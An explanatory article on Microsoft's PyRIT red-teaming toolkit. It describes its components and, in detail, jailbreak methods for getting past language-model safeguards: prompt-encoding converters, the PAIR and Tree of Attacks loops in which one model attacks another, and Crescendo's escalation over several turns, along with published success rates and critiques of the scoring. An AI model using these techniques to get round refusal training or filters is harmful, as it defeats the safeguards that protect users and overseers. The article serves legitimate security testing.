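# Jailbreak and multi-turn attack methods in Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit

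## What PyRIT is and how it was built, 2022 to 2026

PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing generative AI systems, such as chatbots, image generators and the applications built on them. Testers use it to find out whether a system will produce content it should refuse. It sends prompts, then saves and evaluates the responses, and can repeat this thousands of times with little human attention. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI products before release, wrote PyRIT for its own work and published the code in February 2024.

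Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, so that its makers can fix the weaknesses this reveals. With a language model, the attack is usually just text. Safeguards include the developer's training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests; the application builder's system instructions, a standing text that the model receives before the user's first message; and sometimes separate filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Testers call the model or application under test the target, and the objective is a plain statement of what an attack tries to get the target to do.

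### From scripts to a public toolkit

Microsoft had already automated some of this work with Counterfit, a tool it released in 2021 for attacking classical machine-learning systems such as image classifiers. When it announced PyRIT, Microsoft (2024) gave three reasons why Counterfit was poorly suited to generative systems. Testers of generative systems look for security holes and for harmful or false content in the same session. The systems also vary in form, from stand-alone chat applications to features inside existing products. Finally, they are probabilistic, so a system may refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time.

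The main reason to automate red teaming is that generative AI systems behave probabilistically. Suppose a prompt gets past the safeguards in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly conclude that the system can withstand it. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and n at 100, that is about 87%, and an attacker with a script can easily make a hundred attempts. For the same reason, an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the tester judges successful, should always come with a note on whether it counts single attempts or tasks with at least one success. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the AI Red Team's account of its own work, gives probabilistic behaviour as a reason for testing at scale, because repeated runs help the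 team estimate how likely a particular failure is.

The team began red teaming generative systems in 2022 with one-off scripts and added features as it met new kinds of products and risks. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, dates the first public release to 21 February 2024, and Microsoft announced it the next day. That release included a demonstration attack on Gandalf, a public game in which the player tries to get a password out of a chatbot. A paper on the toolkit, with twenty authors, followed in October.

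Microsoft's evidence that automation saves time comes from one exercise on a Copilot assistant. The team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand prompts and scored the output in hours instead of weeks. That is the company's own estimate, and it doesn't show what weeks of manual work would have found. *Lessons* claims only that the team used PyRIT to move from "fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation", which is easier to accept. Microsoft said at the release that the tool does not replace manual testing. Automated runs mark areas that deserve attention, but people still have to look for the blind spots.

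Gary Lopez Munoz is first author of the October paper, and the credits in Microsoft's announcement begin "Project created by Gary Lopez". They also name Richard Lundeen, Roman Lutz, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda and Amanda Minnich under engineering, and 27 more people under broader involvement. There is little other record of what Lopez contributed. Ecosyste.ms' *pyrit* page counts 608 commits (saved changes to the code) by 75 contributors in the public repository up to about May 2025. An account named rlundeen2 made 164 of them, Roman Lutz made 100, and an account named "Gary", presumably Lopez, made 7. Commit counts are a poor measure of who had which idea, and these leave out whatever the team wrote before it opened the repository, which is when Lopez would have done the founding work. It seems fair to call Lopez the originator of PyRIT, but there is too little evidence to credit Lopez personally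 with any particular component or attack, especially in the later versions. By 2025 other people were speaking for the project. Lutz and Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations, were the guests on Talk Python's podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*.

### One prompt, from objective to score

In late 2024, PyRIT had six kinds of component: datasets, orchestrators, converters, targets, scorers and memory. The February announcement listed only five because converters did not yet count as a separate interface. Microsoft compares the components to Lego bricks in its documentation, meaning that a tester should be able to swap one for another of the same kind.

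A harmless test shows how they fit together. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a railway company's chatbot follows its system instructions to discuss only trains. The objective is for the chatbot to write a poem about cats. This tests the company's rule rather than safety training, which doesn't forbid cat poems, but the test works the same way.

The tester stores the objective in a dataset, which holds objectives, ready-made prompts and templates. A template is text with a blank where PyRIT inserts a request. The first release included well-known jailbreaks that were already public.

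An orchestrator controls what an attack sends first, how it handles the response, and when it stops. The simplest one in the current version is *pyrit.executor.attack.PromptSendingAttack*. It prepares one prompt from the objective, sends it, and passes the response to a scorer if the tester has supplied one. By default, it does not retry after a failure. More elaborate orchestrators give the objective to an attacker model, a second language model that writes the prompts. For the railway chatbot, the attacker model might start with a question about station cats and base its next prompt on the response. A prompt and its response make up one turn, and a multi-turn attack uses several turns in one conversation.

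Before PyRIT sends the prompt, one or more converters may change its form. Here the tester has chosen a translation converter, so the chatbot receives the request in Spanish.

In PyRIT, a target is anything the toolkit sends prompts to. It can be a model that answers over the internet, a web page that PyRIT operates through an automated browser, or a file store where a tester plants text for another AI system to read later. In the code, the attacker model and any language model that does the scoring are also targets. This confuses newcomers, which is one reason current versions call the system under test the "objective target".

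If the chatbot replies with four lines in Spanish about a cat on a platform, a scorer then evaluates the reply. Some scorers only check whether a filter blocked the prompt. Others ask a language model a yes-or-no question, here whether the response contains a poem about cats. A scorer can also grade the response and compare the grade with a threshold, which one example in Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* sets at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a multi-turn attack, the score goes back to the orchestrator, which stops or takes another turn. If a scorer misclassifies a polite refusal that mentions cats as a poem, it will report a false success and end the attack early.

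Memory is the database in which PyRIT stores prompts, responses and scores. Attacks that span several messages depend on it because many models retain nothing between requests, so PyRIT has to resend the earlier messages with each new one. Memory holds both the original and the converted text of every prompt. PyRIT uses the converted text to rebuild the conversation as the target received it, while the original lets the tester read prompts that were converted into encoded symbols. The tester can also send the original without conversion to check whether the conversion changed the result.

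### What converters change

The simplest converters alter characters by a fixed rule and need no language model. ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "poem" becomes "cbrz". Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, turns "cat" into "Y2F0". Others swap neighbouring letters, insert punctuation or replace letters with similar-looking symbols.

Translation and rephrasing converters usually use a language model. One translation converter can translate the whole prompt, and a newer one translates each word into a randomly chosen language. Rephrasing converters use a model to change the tone or wording of a request. Their output can vary from run to run, which makes results harder to reproduce than with ROT13. The model may also change the original meaning.

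A third option is to change the medium. PyRIT can turn text into speech, lay it over an image or put it in a PDF. Version 0.7.0 added the first video converter, which inserts an image into a video. PyRIT also has a human-in-the-loop converter, which lets the tester review and edit a prompt before sending it.

Testers can stack converters, and the order matters. Encoding "cat" in Base64 and then applying ROT13 gives "L2S0", while applying ROT13 first gives "cG5n". Since version 0.10, testers can also apply a converter to part of a prompt, for example translating the first half and leaving the rest unchanged.

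Converted prompts may get past several kinds of safeguard. A filter that searches for particular words finds none of them in "cbrz". A classifier trained on ordinary English sentences has little to go on when the input is in a rare language or is audio. Refusal training has a related gap. Language models learn many languages and common encodings from the enormous body of text used in their initial training, but the examples that teach them to refuse are far fewer and mostly in plain prose. A model may therefore be able to read a disguised request without recognising it as one to refuse. This is a possibility to test for, and developers can close such gaps by adding converted text to the training examples.

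A failed attempt with a converter is harder to interpret than a success. The railway chatbot may have refused an encoded request because its safeguards caught it, or it may have failed to decode the request. A success rate counts both as failures, so telling them apart requires reading the response.

### From orchestrators to attacks

By August 2024, two months before the paper, version 0.4.0 already contained several attacks from the research literature. PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning each use one model to attack another, and Crescendo escalates over several turns. The version also included the team's own general-purpose loop, the Red Teaming Orchestrator. Later release notes also list many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long invented dialogue before the request, as well as Skeleton Key, FlipAttack and the context compliance attack.

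Different contributors had written these orchestrators, and it showed. Lundeen (2024), writing on the project's blog, went through the mismatches with some exasperation. The limit on the length of a conversation had one name in PAIR and another in Crescendo, and the user had to set it in a different place. Crescendo returned a score where the others mostly returned a conversation. In December 2024 the team put all four multi-turn orchestrators under one common interface, so that a tester could in most cases replace one with another and leave the rest of the set-up alone. The names have shifted more than once since, which matters to anyone following an old tutorial:

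| Role | August 2024 (0.4.0) | December 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | `prompt_target` | `objective_target` | `objective_target` |
| Attacker model | `red_teaming_chat` | `adversarial_chat` | adversarial target |
| Goal | `attack_strategy` in the Red Teaming Orchestrator | `objective` | `objective` |
| Limit on turns | `max_conversation_depth` (PAIR), `max_rounds` (Crescendo) | `max_turns` | `max_turns` for Red Teaming and Crescendo |
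| Component that runs the attack | orchestrator | orchestrator | attack |

The larger rewrite came with version 0.10. Version 0.9.0, released on 5 May 2025, still had orchestrators. A release candidate for 0.10, dated 4 September 2025 in TrustThink's catalogue entry *PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI)* (2025), replaced them with a family of components called executors, which are mainly attacks. Part of the change is only in vocabulary. The scoring engine gives feedback "to the orchestrator" in Microsoft's January 2025 documentation and "to the attack" in the current text.

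A more fundamental change was the separation of objectives from prompts, for which earlier versions had used a single data type. In the notes for 0.10.0 in Microsoft's *Releases*, the developers point out that many different prompts can serve one objective, and that a scorer does better with the objective because a prompt may conceal its purpose. In the railway example, the attacker model's prompt might be an innocent question about station cats. A scorer that sees only that question and a helpful answer cannot tell that the tester wanted a poem. The team also began to save the outcome of each attack in the database. It described the rewrite as groundwork for automated testing from the command line, and promised to phase out old names gradually from then on.

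Such changes affect results as well as code. Version 0.9.0, for instance, removed a "harm-specific prevention" from Crescendo, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit*. Two teams that report a test "with PyRIT" may have run different attacks, so a success rate should come with a version number.

Microsoft also put PyRIT inside a commercial product, the AI Red Teaming Agent. *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a public preview on 4 April 2025 in Azure AI Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. The customer chooses attack techniques by complexity (easy, moderate or difficult) or picks PyRIT converters by name. A language model that Microsoft tuned for the purpose supplies adversarial prompts, an evaluator scores each pair of prompt and response, and the customer receives a scorecard with attack success rates per attempt. At launch the recommended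 techniques were all single-turn, so a good scorecard was no evidence that an application could resist attacks over a longer conversation. In May 2026 Microsoft released Rampart, a tool meant to help developers design more secure AI agents. CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents* reported that Microsoft built Rampart on top of PyRIT.

As of early December 2026, the current version is 1.2.1, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT* page on the Python Package Index. It includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for manual testing called CoPyRIT, and the Python framework that both are built on. The project's June 2026 overview of multi-turn attacks has six entries, including Red Teaming, Crescendo and Tree of Attacks with Pruning. PAIR, one of the four orchestrators of 2024, no longer has its own entry.

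## PAIR and Tree of Attacks: one model attacks another

PyRIT's simplest multi-turn attack is `RedTeamingAttack`, formerly called the Red Teaming Orchestrator. The attacker model keeps writing prompts until the scorer marks a response as meeting the objective or the turns run out.

The attacker model has a separate conversation from the target's. Its instructions contain the objective, and after each turn it receives the target's response and, by default, the scorer's verdict. In the 2025 version, Microsoft started this conversation with "How can I help you?" to give the attacker model something to reply to, and the default limit was five turns. Microsoft has since raised the limit to ten and added an option to score only the last turn. That option reduces calls to the scorer, but the attack then always uses all its turns because no earlier score can end it.

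The loop has no built-in plan for getting from an innocent question to the objective, so any strategy has to come from the attacker model and its instructions. The results can be clumsy. In an example Microsoft ran in June 2026 with a limit of two turns, the attacker model asked a harmless question and got a helpful answer. It then asked outright for what the target was supposed to refuse, and the target refused.

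### The Gandalf test

In a published test, the PyRIT team ran this loop on Gandalf, the password game from PyRIT's first release, in which the chatbot's defences get stronger with each level. With GPT-4o as the attacker model, the loop solved the first four of the ten levels.

A scorer decided whether each level was solved by answering a true/false question. In some of the printed transcripts, it accepted a word that differs from the password stated for that level. These may be misprints. If they are not, the scorer checks only whether the chatbot appears to have revealed a password, so a chatbot that made one up would count as beaten. In Gandalf, the player can check the word by entering it into the game. Most red-teaming objectives have no such check, so testers must rely on the scorer's judgment.

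### PAIR: refinement from feedback

Four months before PyRIT's release, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, described a more disciplined version of the loop called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). PAIR only needs to send prompts and read responses, and its prompts are ordinary prose. GCG, the leading automated attack at the time, searches for character strings that make a model comply. It needs access to the model's internal parameters, used about 256,000 queries per task in the paper's tests, and finds strings that look like gibberish.

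Suppose the target is the railway chatbot and the objective is again a poem about cats. The attacker model might begin by asking for a verse about the station cat to print on a poster. The chatbot declines. A judge, the equivalent of PyRIT's scorer, reads the prompt and the response and returns a score of 0. The attacker model receives all three and writes a short assessment of what to improve before writing the next prompt.

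Chao and colleagues removed parts of the attacker's instructions to test how much each mattered, using the open model Vicuna as the target. Without the assessment, the success rate fell from 93% to 87%, and without the example prompts it fell to 76%. But their main experiment, with what looks like the same default set-up, gave 88% rather than 93%, so the six-point drop from removing the assessment could easily be noise.

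Only the attacker model sees the history. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones, so for the target, PAIR is a series of single-turn attacks. The same is true of Tree of Attacks as published, although Microsoft's documentation lists it as a multi-turn attack. Later researchers have applied tree search to whole dialogues. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* that earlier methods left most of the possible multi-turn attacks unexplored.

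PAIR runs many streams of refinement in parallel because a single stream can get stuck on a bad idea. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of at most three prompts each, for a maximum of 90 queries per task. They kept the streams short because most successes came on the first or second prompt. With streams of more than 50 prompts, performance dropped as the attacker model began to repeat itself. The streams used three kinds of instruction, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeals to authority. When the team tried each kind alone against Vicuna, role-play worked best.

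The July 2024 revision of the paper reports success rates on 100 tasks, counting a task as a success if at least one of its prompts worked. With the open model Mixtral as attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% of tasks against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. It succeeded on only 4% against Llama 2, and on 3% and 0% against two early Claude models. Successful attacks on the GPT-4 model took 23.7 queries on average.

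These rates are probably too low because the judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, misses many jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 responses. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless responses, while GPT-4 missed 7% and wrongly flagged 16%. The team chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks and because anyone can rerun an open model.

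### Tree of Attacks: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) keeps PAIR's loop but lets each line of refinement split into branches. Its three settings are the branching factor (the number of new prompts the attacker model writes from each existing one), the width (the number of branches kept after each round) and the depth (the number of rounds).

In the railway example, with a branching factor of 2, the attacker model might turn the failed request for a poster verse into two new requests, one for a children's rhyme about the station cat and one for a poem about the station clock. Before either goes to the target, an evaluator model checks whether it still matches the objective. The clock poem doesn't, so the attack discards it. The chatbot might well have answered that prompt, but the attack would have wasted a query on a useless answer.

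The attack sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the attack. Otherwise, the attack keeps the highest-scoring branches, up to the width, and deletes the rest. Each branch it keeps enters the next round with its own history of prompts, responses and scores.

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both attacks on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna as attacker and GPT-4 as judge. The success rates are again per task, and the query counts are means over all tasks:

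| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: queries | Tree of Attacks: success | Tree of Attacks: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

On the GPT models, Tree of Attacks succeeded more often than PAIR with fewer queries. It also succeeded more often against Claude 3 Opus, but it used twice as many queries, so part of that advantage may come from the extra attempts. The same judge steers the search, ends it and counts the successes, which is a weakness because an attack with many tries has many chances to find a response that the judge wrongly passes. The team also labelled responses by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and found qualitatively similar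 results.

They then removed one feature at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the unbranched attack 40 times and counted a task as solved if any repetition worked. Without the off-topic check, it fell from 84% to 72%, and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. The success rate probably fell because the attack keeps only ten branches each round, and off-topic prompts can take the places of useful ones. With 50 tasks, that drop is six tasks, so the evidence that the check improves the success rate is weaker than the evidence that it saves queries.

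When the team put Llama Guard behind GPT-4o to replace unsafe responses with refusals, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time, about as often as before, but the mean number of queries tripled to 50. Some successful prompts also worked on other models. Of 42 that the attack found against GPT-4 Turbo, 34 worked on GPT-4o, 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2.

### PyRIT's versions and their query limits

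Mehrotra and colleagues point out that PAIR is Tree of Attacks with a branching factor of 1 and no pruning, and PyRIT's developers built it that way. In the 2025 version, Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.orchestrator.multi_turn.pair_orchestrator* calls the Tree of Attacks orchestrator with a width of 1, a branching factor of 1, a depth of 3 and the off-topic check switched off. Each run therefore makes at most three prompts, one per round, which corresponds to one of the 30 streams in the PAIR paper. The code fixed the width at 1, so a tester who wanted all 30 had to run the attack 30 times.

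The current `PAIRAttack` lets the tester set the number of streams. Its default width of 3 and depth of 5 match those of Tree of Attacks and allow at most 15 prompts. The default number of streams is closer to the paper's, but the attack still uses fewer, longer streams, whereas Chao and colleagues found that more, shorter streams worked better. `PAIRAttack` also reuses the attacker instructions from Tree of Attacks, whereas the 2025 version had a separate file for PAIR.

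Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack* lists a default width of 3, a depth of 5 and a branching factor of 2 for Tree of Attacks, the same values as in the 2025 orchestrator. The maximum number of prompts depends on whether the branches split in the first round. If they do, each of the five rounds can send 3 × 2 = 6 prompts, or 30 in all. If they don't, the first round sends one prompt per starting branch, and the maximum is 3 + 4 × 6 = 27.

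The written description is ambiguous about whether branching starts in the first round, but a recorded run shows that it does not. Microsoft's *Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Multi-Turn)* shows a run from March 2026 with a width of 4 and the default branching factor. It sent four prompts in its first round, where branching would have produced eight. The default limit is therefore 27. Three of the four prompts got the lowest possible score and the fourth got the highest, so the attack ended after one round, before any branching.

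These limits apply only to prompts sent to the target. In a default run, each prompt can also require a call to the attacker model, an off-topic check and a call to the scorer, so 27 prompts can require 108 model calls before any retries.

The published Tree of Attacks used a branching factor of 4, a width of 10 and a depth of 10. The search starts from a single root, so the first round produces 4 prompts and the second 16. From the third round on, 10 surviving branches produce 40 prompts per round. The maximum is 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 prompts.

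| Version | Streams or width | Depth | Branching factor | Most prompts to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, as published | 30 | 3 | 1 | 90 |
| PAIR, PyRIT 2025 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PAIR, PyRIT 2026 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Tree of Attacks, as published | 10 | 10 | 4 | 340 |
| Tree of Attacks, PyRIT | 3 | 5 | 2 | 27 |

The published attack rarely came near its limit. Even against Llama 2, where it failed on 96% of tasks, it sent only 66.4 prompts on average. With so few early successes to lower that average, pruning probably removed most of the candidates before they reached the target.

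### Why a default run says little about the published rates

PyRIT's PAIR ran one stream per task by default in 2025, while Chao and colleagues used 30 streams to break GPT-4 on 48% of tasks. A 5% success rate with the default settings therefore doesn't show that the target is much safer than that GPT-4 model, because the number of attempts alone could account for the gap. If every stream on every task had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 48% over 30 streams would imply a chance of about 2% per stream. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the true average for one stream is probably higher, but it could still be far below 48%.

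PyRIT also defines success more leniently than the paper. Its Tree of Attacks currently accepts a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.8 in Microsoft's 2025 version, while the paper required the top score. In one of the June 2026 examples, the objective was to get instructions for picking a lock. The target suggested finding another way in or calling a locksmith. The scorer gave this response 0.85, even though its own comment was that the response did not explain how to pick a lock. Microsoft's printout shows the attack as a success with 9 out of 10, but it would have failed under the paper's rule.

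PAIR's success also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of tasks with Mixtral as attacker and on 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its trouble keeping to the required output format. Microsoft recommends an attacker model without content moderation. A tester who uses an ordinary commercial model may get a low success rate because the attacker refuses to write the prompts, and that rate would not measure how well the target resists attacks.

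Copying the papers' settings removes only some of these differences. garak, another open-source toolkit for testing language models, keeps the published branching factor, width and depth for Tree of Attacks, but its default attacker and evaluator are newer models than the paper's. In PyRIT, the same three values would allow 370 prompts instead of 340, because the first round starts with ten branches rather than four. A tester can reproduce PAIR's limit of 90 prompts in the current version of PyRIT with a width of 30 and a depth of 3, but would still need the original tasks, judge and attacker instructions for a fair comparison. Default runs are better for comparing two versions of the same application, provided the attacker model, scorer and settings stay the same.

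## Crescendo: escalation over several turns

Crescendo opens with a mild, general question and moves closer to the objective with each turn, mostly by asking the target to do something with what it has just written. The attack only works if the target sees the whole conversation; PAIR and the published Tree of Attacks don't require this. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), who all worked at Microsoft, described Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The paper came out in April 2024, and the USENIX Security conference published the final version in August 2025.

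With the railway chatbot, the attacker might start by asking which animals have lived at famous stations. The chatbot lists a few, with a cat second. The attacker then asks what passengers liked about the second animal, asks for the answer in four short lines, and finally writes "now make them rhyme". The chatbot ends up writing a poem about a cat, although the attacker never asks for one in any single prompt.

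Russinovich and colleagues think Crescendo works because language models tend to continue patterns and give a lot of weight to recent text, especially their own. The researchers compare it to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one.

Crescendo's developers first tested the attack by hand on ten tasks and six chat systems built on versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama 2, with at most four attempts per task. It worked in 59 of the 60 combinations, although in two of these a filter then blocked the output. The models tested here and in all the results below date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores can't be taken as scores for current models.

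### The profanity test

To see how much the earlier turns matter, the team analyzed a short attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model whose output probabilities they could read directly. The goal was to get the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The team first requested a short history of English swearing, then a short history of the word, and finally a paragraph using the word, which they referred to as "it". Llama 2 usually began a refusal with "I" and an acceptance with "Sure", so the team measured success by the probability of "Sure".

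| Prompts in the conversation | Success of the last prompt |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of swearing, history of the word, paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| The same three, but the last prompt names the word | under 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the conversation already contained a history of the word and the only change was that the user named the word instead of writing "it". Llama 2's refusals seem to have depended heavily on the wording of the latest message and much less on its meaning in context.

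In a further test, the team gave Llama 2 its own answer to the second prompt one sentence at a time and measured the probability of "Sure" after each addition. The probability rose as the answer got longer, except after a sentence pointing out that the word is controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the probability still reached 100% without it, so no single sentence was responsible.

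This is good evidence that context can override a refusal, but it comes from one short sequence on one model. The measure also covers only the first word of the response, and a response that starts with "Sure" can still be useless.

### The automated version

Russinovich and colleagues automated the attack in a tool called Crescendomation, using GPT-4 as both attacker model and judge. The tool keeps separate histories for the target and the attacker model. The target's history contains only the prompts it answered and its responses. The attacker model's history also includes the refused prompts, the judges' verdicts and a summary of each response, so the attacker can learn from failures that are no longer in the target's history.

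Each round has up to five steps:

1. The attacker model reads the objective, its history and the last response. It writes the next prompt and a summary of that response.
2. The tool adds the prompt to the target's history and gets a response.
3. A refusal judge checks whether the target refused or a filter blocked the exchange. If so, the tool backtracks: it deletes the prompt from the target's history, and the attacker model writes another one in the next round. The limit is ten backtracks per run.
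4. If there was no refusal, a success judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, a percentage and an explanation.
5. A second success judge reads the explanation and can reverse the verdict.

The second judge is there because GPT-4 sometimes agreed that a response did what the objective asked, then marked it as a failure because the content broke safety rules. According to the team, the extra check greatly reduces such errors but introduces a few of its own.

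The team also measured the effect of backtracking on 15 tasks, using GPT-4 as the target and allowing 0, 5 or 10 backtracks. Without backtracking, the attack succeeded every time on one political misinformation task but had difficulty with a hate-speech task. Allowing 20 rounds instead of 10 partly made up for having fewer backtracks. Backtracking probably helps because it removes the target's refusals from the conversation, and the target may otherwise stay consistent with them.

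### What PyRIT changes

The team released Crescendomation as part of PyRIT, so researchers who use the released code are running PyRIT's version. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, used it with GPT-4o as the attacker model and a limit of eight turns. It differs in several ways from the algorithm in the paper:

| | Algorithm as printed | `CrescendoOrchestrator` (older) | `CrescendoAttack` (2026) |
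|---|---|---|---|
| Judging success | Two judges | One scorer, threshold 0.7 | One scorer, threshold 0.8 |
| After the first success | Continues to the last round | Stops | Stops |
| A refused prompt | Uses up a round | Does not count as a turn | Does not count as a turn |
| Default limits | 10 rounds, 10 backtracks | 10 turns, 10 backtracks | 10 turns, 10 backtracks |
| Most prompts to the target in one run | 10 | 20 | 20 |

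The printed algorithm may be simplified. It has no rule for stopping early, but elsewhere in the paper the team describes a loop that continues until the attack succeeds.

PyRIT's maximum of 20 prompts consists of ten that are refused and ten that count as turns. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo* shows that the attack stops checking for refusals after the tenth backtrack. Any later refusal stays in the conversation and uses up a turn. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.orchestrator.multi_turn.crescendo_orchestrator* has the same rule for the older version.

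When the target refuses a prompt, PyRIT's code backtracks by copying the target's conversation without the refused turn. It leaves the attacker model's conversation alone, then shows the attacker model the rejected prompt and asks for a different approach. Microsoft's documentation page *Crescendo Attack (Multi-Turn)* incorrectly says that the attack "backtracks the adversarial LLM's memory".

Backtracking also limits what a tester can attack, because `CrescendoAttack` requires a target with an editable conversation history. An application that stores conversations on its own servers may not allow editing. Its users can't delete a refusal either, but they can start again, as Russinovich and colleagues did in their manual tests when a chat interface had no edit button.

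PyRIT uses one scorer instead of two judges, so it has no second check on whether an attack succeeded. Unless the tester supplies other scorers, `CrescendoAttack` uses the attacker model to detect refusals and score success. If that model has no content moderation, as Microsoft recommends, it should be less likely to mark a successful attack as a failure on safety grounds, which is the error the second judge was meant to catch. It can still mark a failed attack as a success.

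PyRIT seems to have reported a false success in an example that Microsoft ran in June 2026, where the objective was to get step-by-step instructions for picking a lock. Over two turns, the target produced a survey of historical methods and a survey of modern tools, neither of which takes the reader through opening a lock. The scorer still gave the second response the maximum score of 1.0, with a comment that it contained step-by-step instructions, so PyRIT counted the attack as successful.

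Crescendo is especially prone to this error because its early prompts are meant to produce responses close to the objective. Song (2026) reports in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT's language-model scorers have flagged harmless responses that sounded dangerous and missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers. The PyRIT team has since collected several hundred human-labeled examples that testers can use to evaluate their own scorers.

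### The 50-task comparison

Russinovich and colleagues used 50 harmful requests, which the PAIR team had selected from the AdvBench collection, to compare Crescendomation with four other attacks. These were PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking, the Contextual Interaction Attack (which asks preparatory questions before the real one) and Chain of Attack (which optimises its prompts automatically). The first figure in the table is the success rate per attempt, and the second is the share of tasks with at least one success in ten attempts.

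| Attack | GPT-4: per attempt | GPT-4: at least one | Gemini Pro: per attempt | Gemini Pro: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendomation | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

Chain of Attack has the same figure in both columns, apparently because the team used the method's built-in parallel runs instead of ten separate attempts. Its second figure is therefore not comparable with the others.

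In the abstract, the team describes Crescendomation's performance on GPT-4 as "29-61% higher" than that of the other attacks. The gaps in percentage points are smaller: 56.2 − 40.0 = 16.2 points over PAIR, and 56.2 − 22.0 = 34.2 points over Chain of Attack. The published range comes from dividing these gaps by Crescendomation's own rate, since 16.2 / 56.2 is 29% and 34.2 / 56.2 is 61%. An increase is normally calculated by dividing by the other attack's rate, which would make Crescendomation's rate about 40% higher than PAIR's. The abstract's "49-71%" for Gemini Pro comes from the same calculation as the GPT-4 range, and the gaps there are 40 to 59 points.

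Crescendomation did best in every column, but the comparison favours it somewhat. As in the Tree of Attacks tests, the same judges guide the attack and count its successes. Each Crescendomation attempt is also a conversation of up to ten rounds that counts as a success if any response passes. For PAIR, the team randomly picked one of the top-scoring prompts from each run. The team's version of many-shot jailbreaking was probably weaker than the original because they could not get suitable examples from the public model the method's inventors suggested, and took them from another dataset.

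Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, who are also at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that attack success rates often fail to support conclusions about which attack is better or which system is safer. PAIR's results vary with the set-up. It broke 76% of tasks on GPT-4 in this test and 60% in the test by Mehrotra and colleagues.

Crescendomation had similar results in a larger test on GPT-4, which used 100 random tasks from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. It succeeded in 63.2% of attempts and at least once on 91% of the tasks, compared with 38.9% and 70% for many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers then completed the remaining nine tasks by running Crescendo by hand, so a failed automated run is weak evidence that a target is safe.

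The paper also lists the fewest turns needed for each of 15 tasks on five models. In 66 of the 75 combinations, the shortest successful attack took fewer than five turns, and in three the tool never succeeded. These are best cases from repeated runs, so a typical attack may take longer. In 13 combinations one turn was enough, so gradual escalation cannot explain those successes. Several of these involved opinion articles, and the models may have had weak safeguards against writing them.

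### Per attempt and best of ten

At a per-attempt rate of 56.2%, a single run against GPT-4 on a task picked at random from the 50 had slightly better than even odds of success. A defender can use this rate to estimate how many conversations an attacker needs, and so how much time there is to notice a pattern and block the account. The best-of-ten figure measures how many tasks an attacker can complete within ten attempts each, and it matters more when a single harmful response is enough to do damage.

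A safeguard can greatly reduce the success rate per attempt but barely change the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If it halves the rate per attempt from 56% to 28%, the chance of at least one success in ten is still 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96%, assuming all tasks are equally difficult and attempts are independent.

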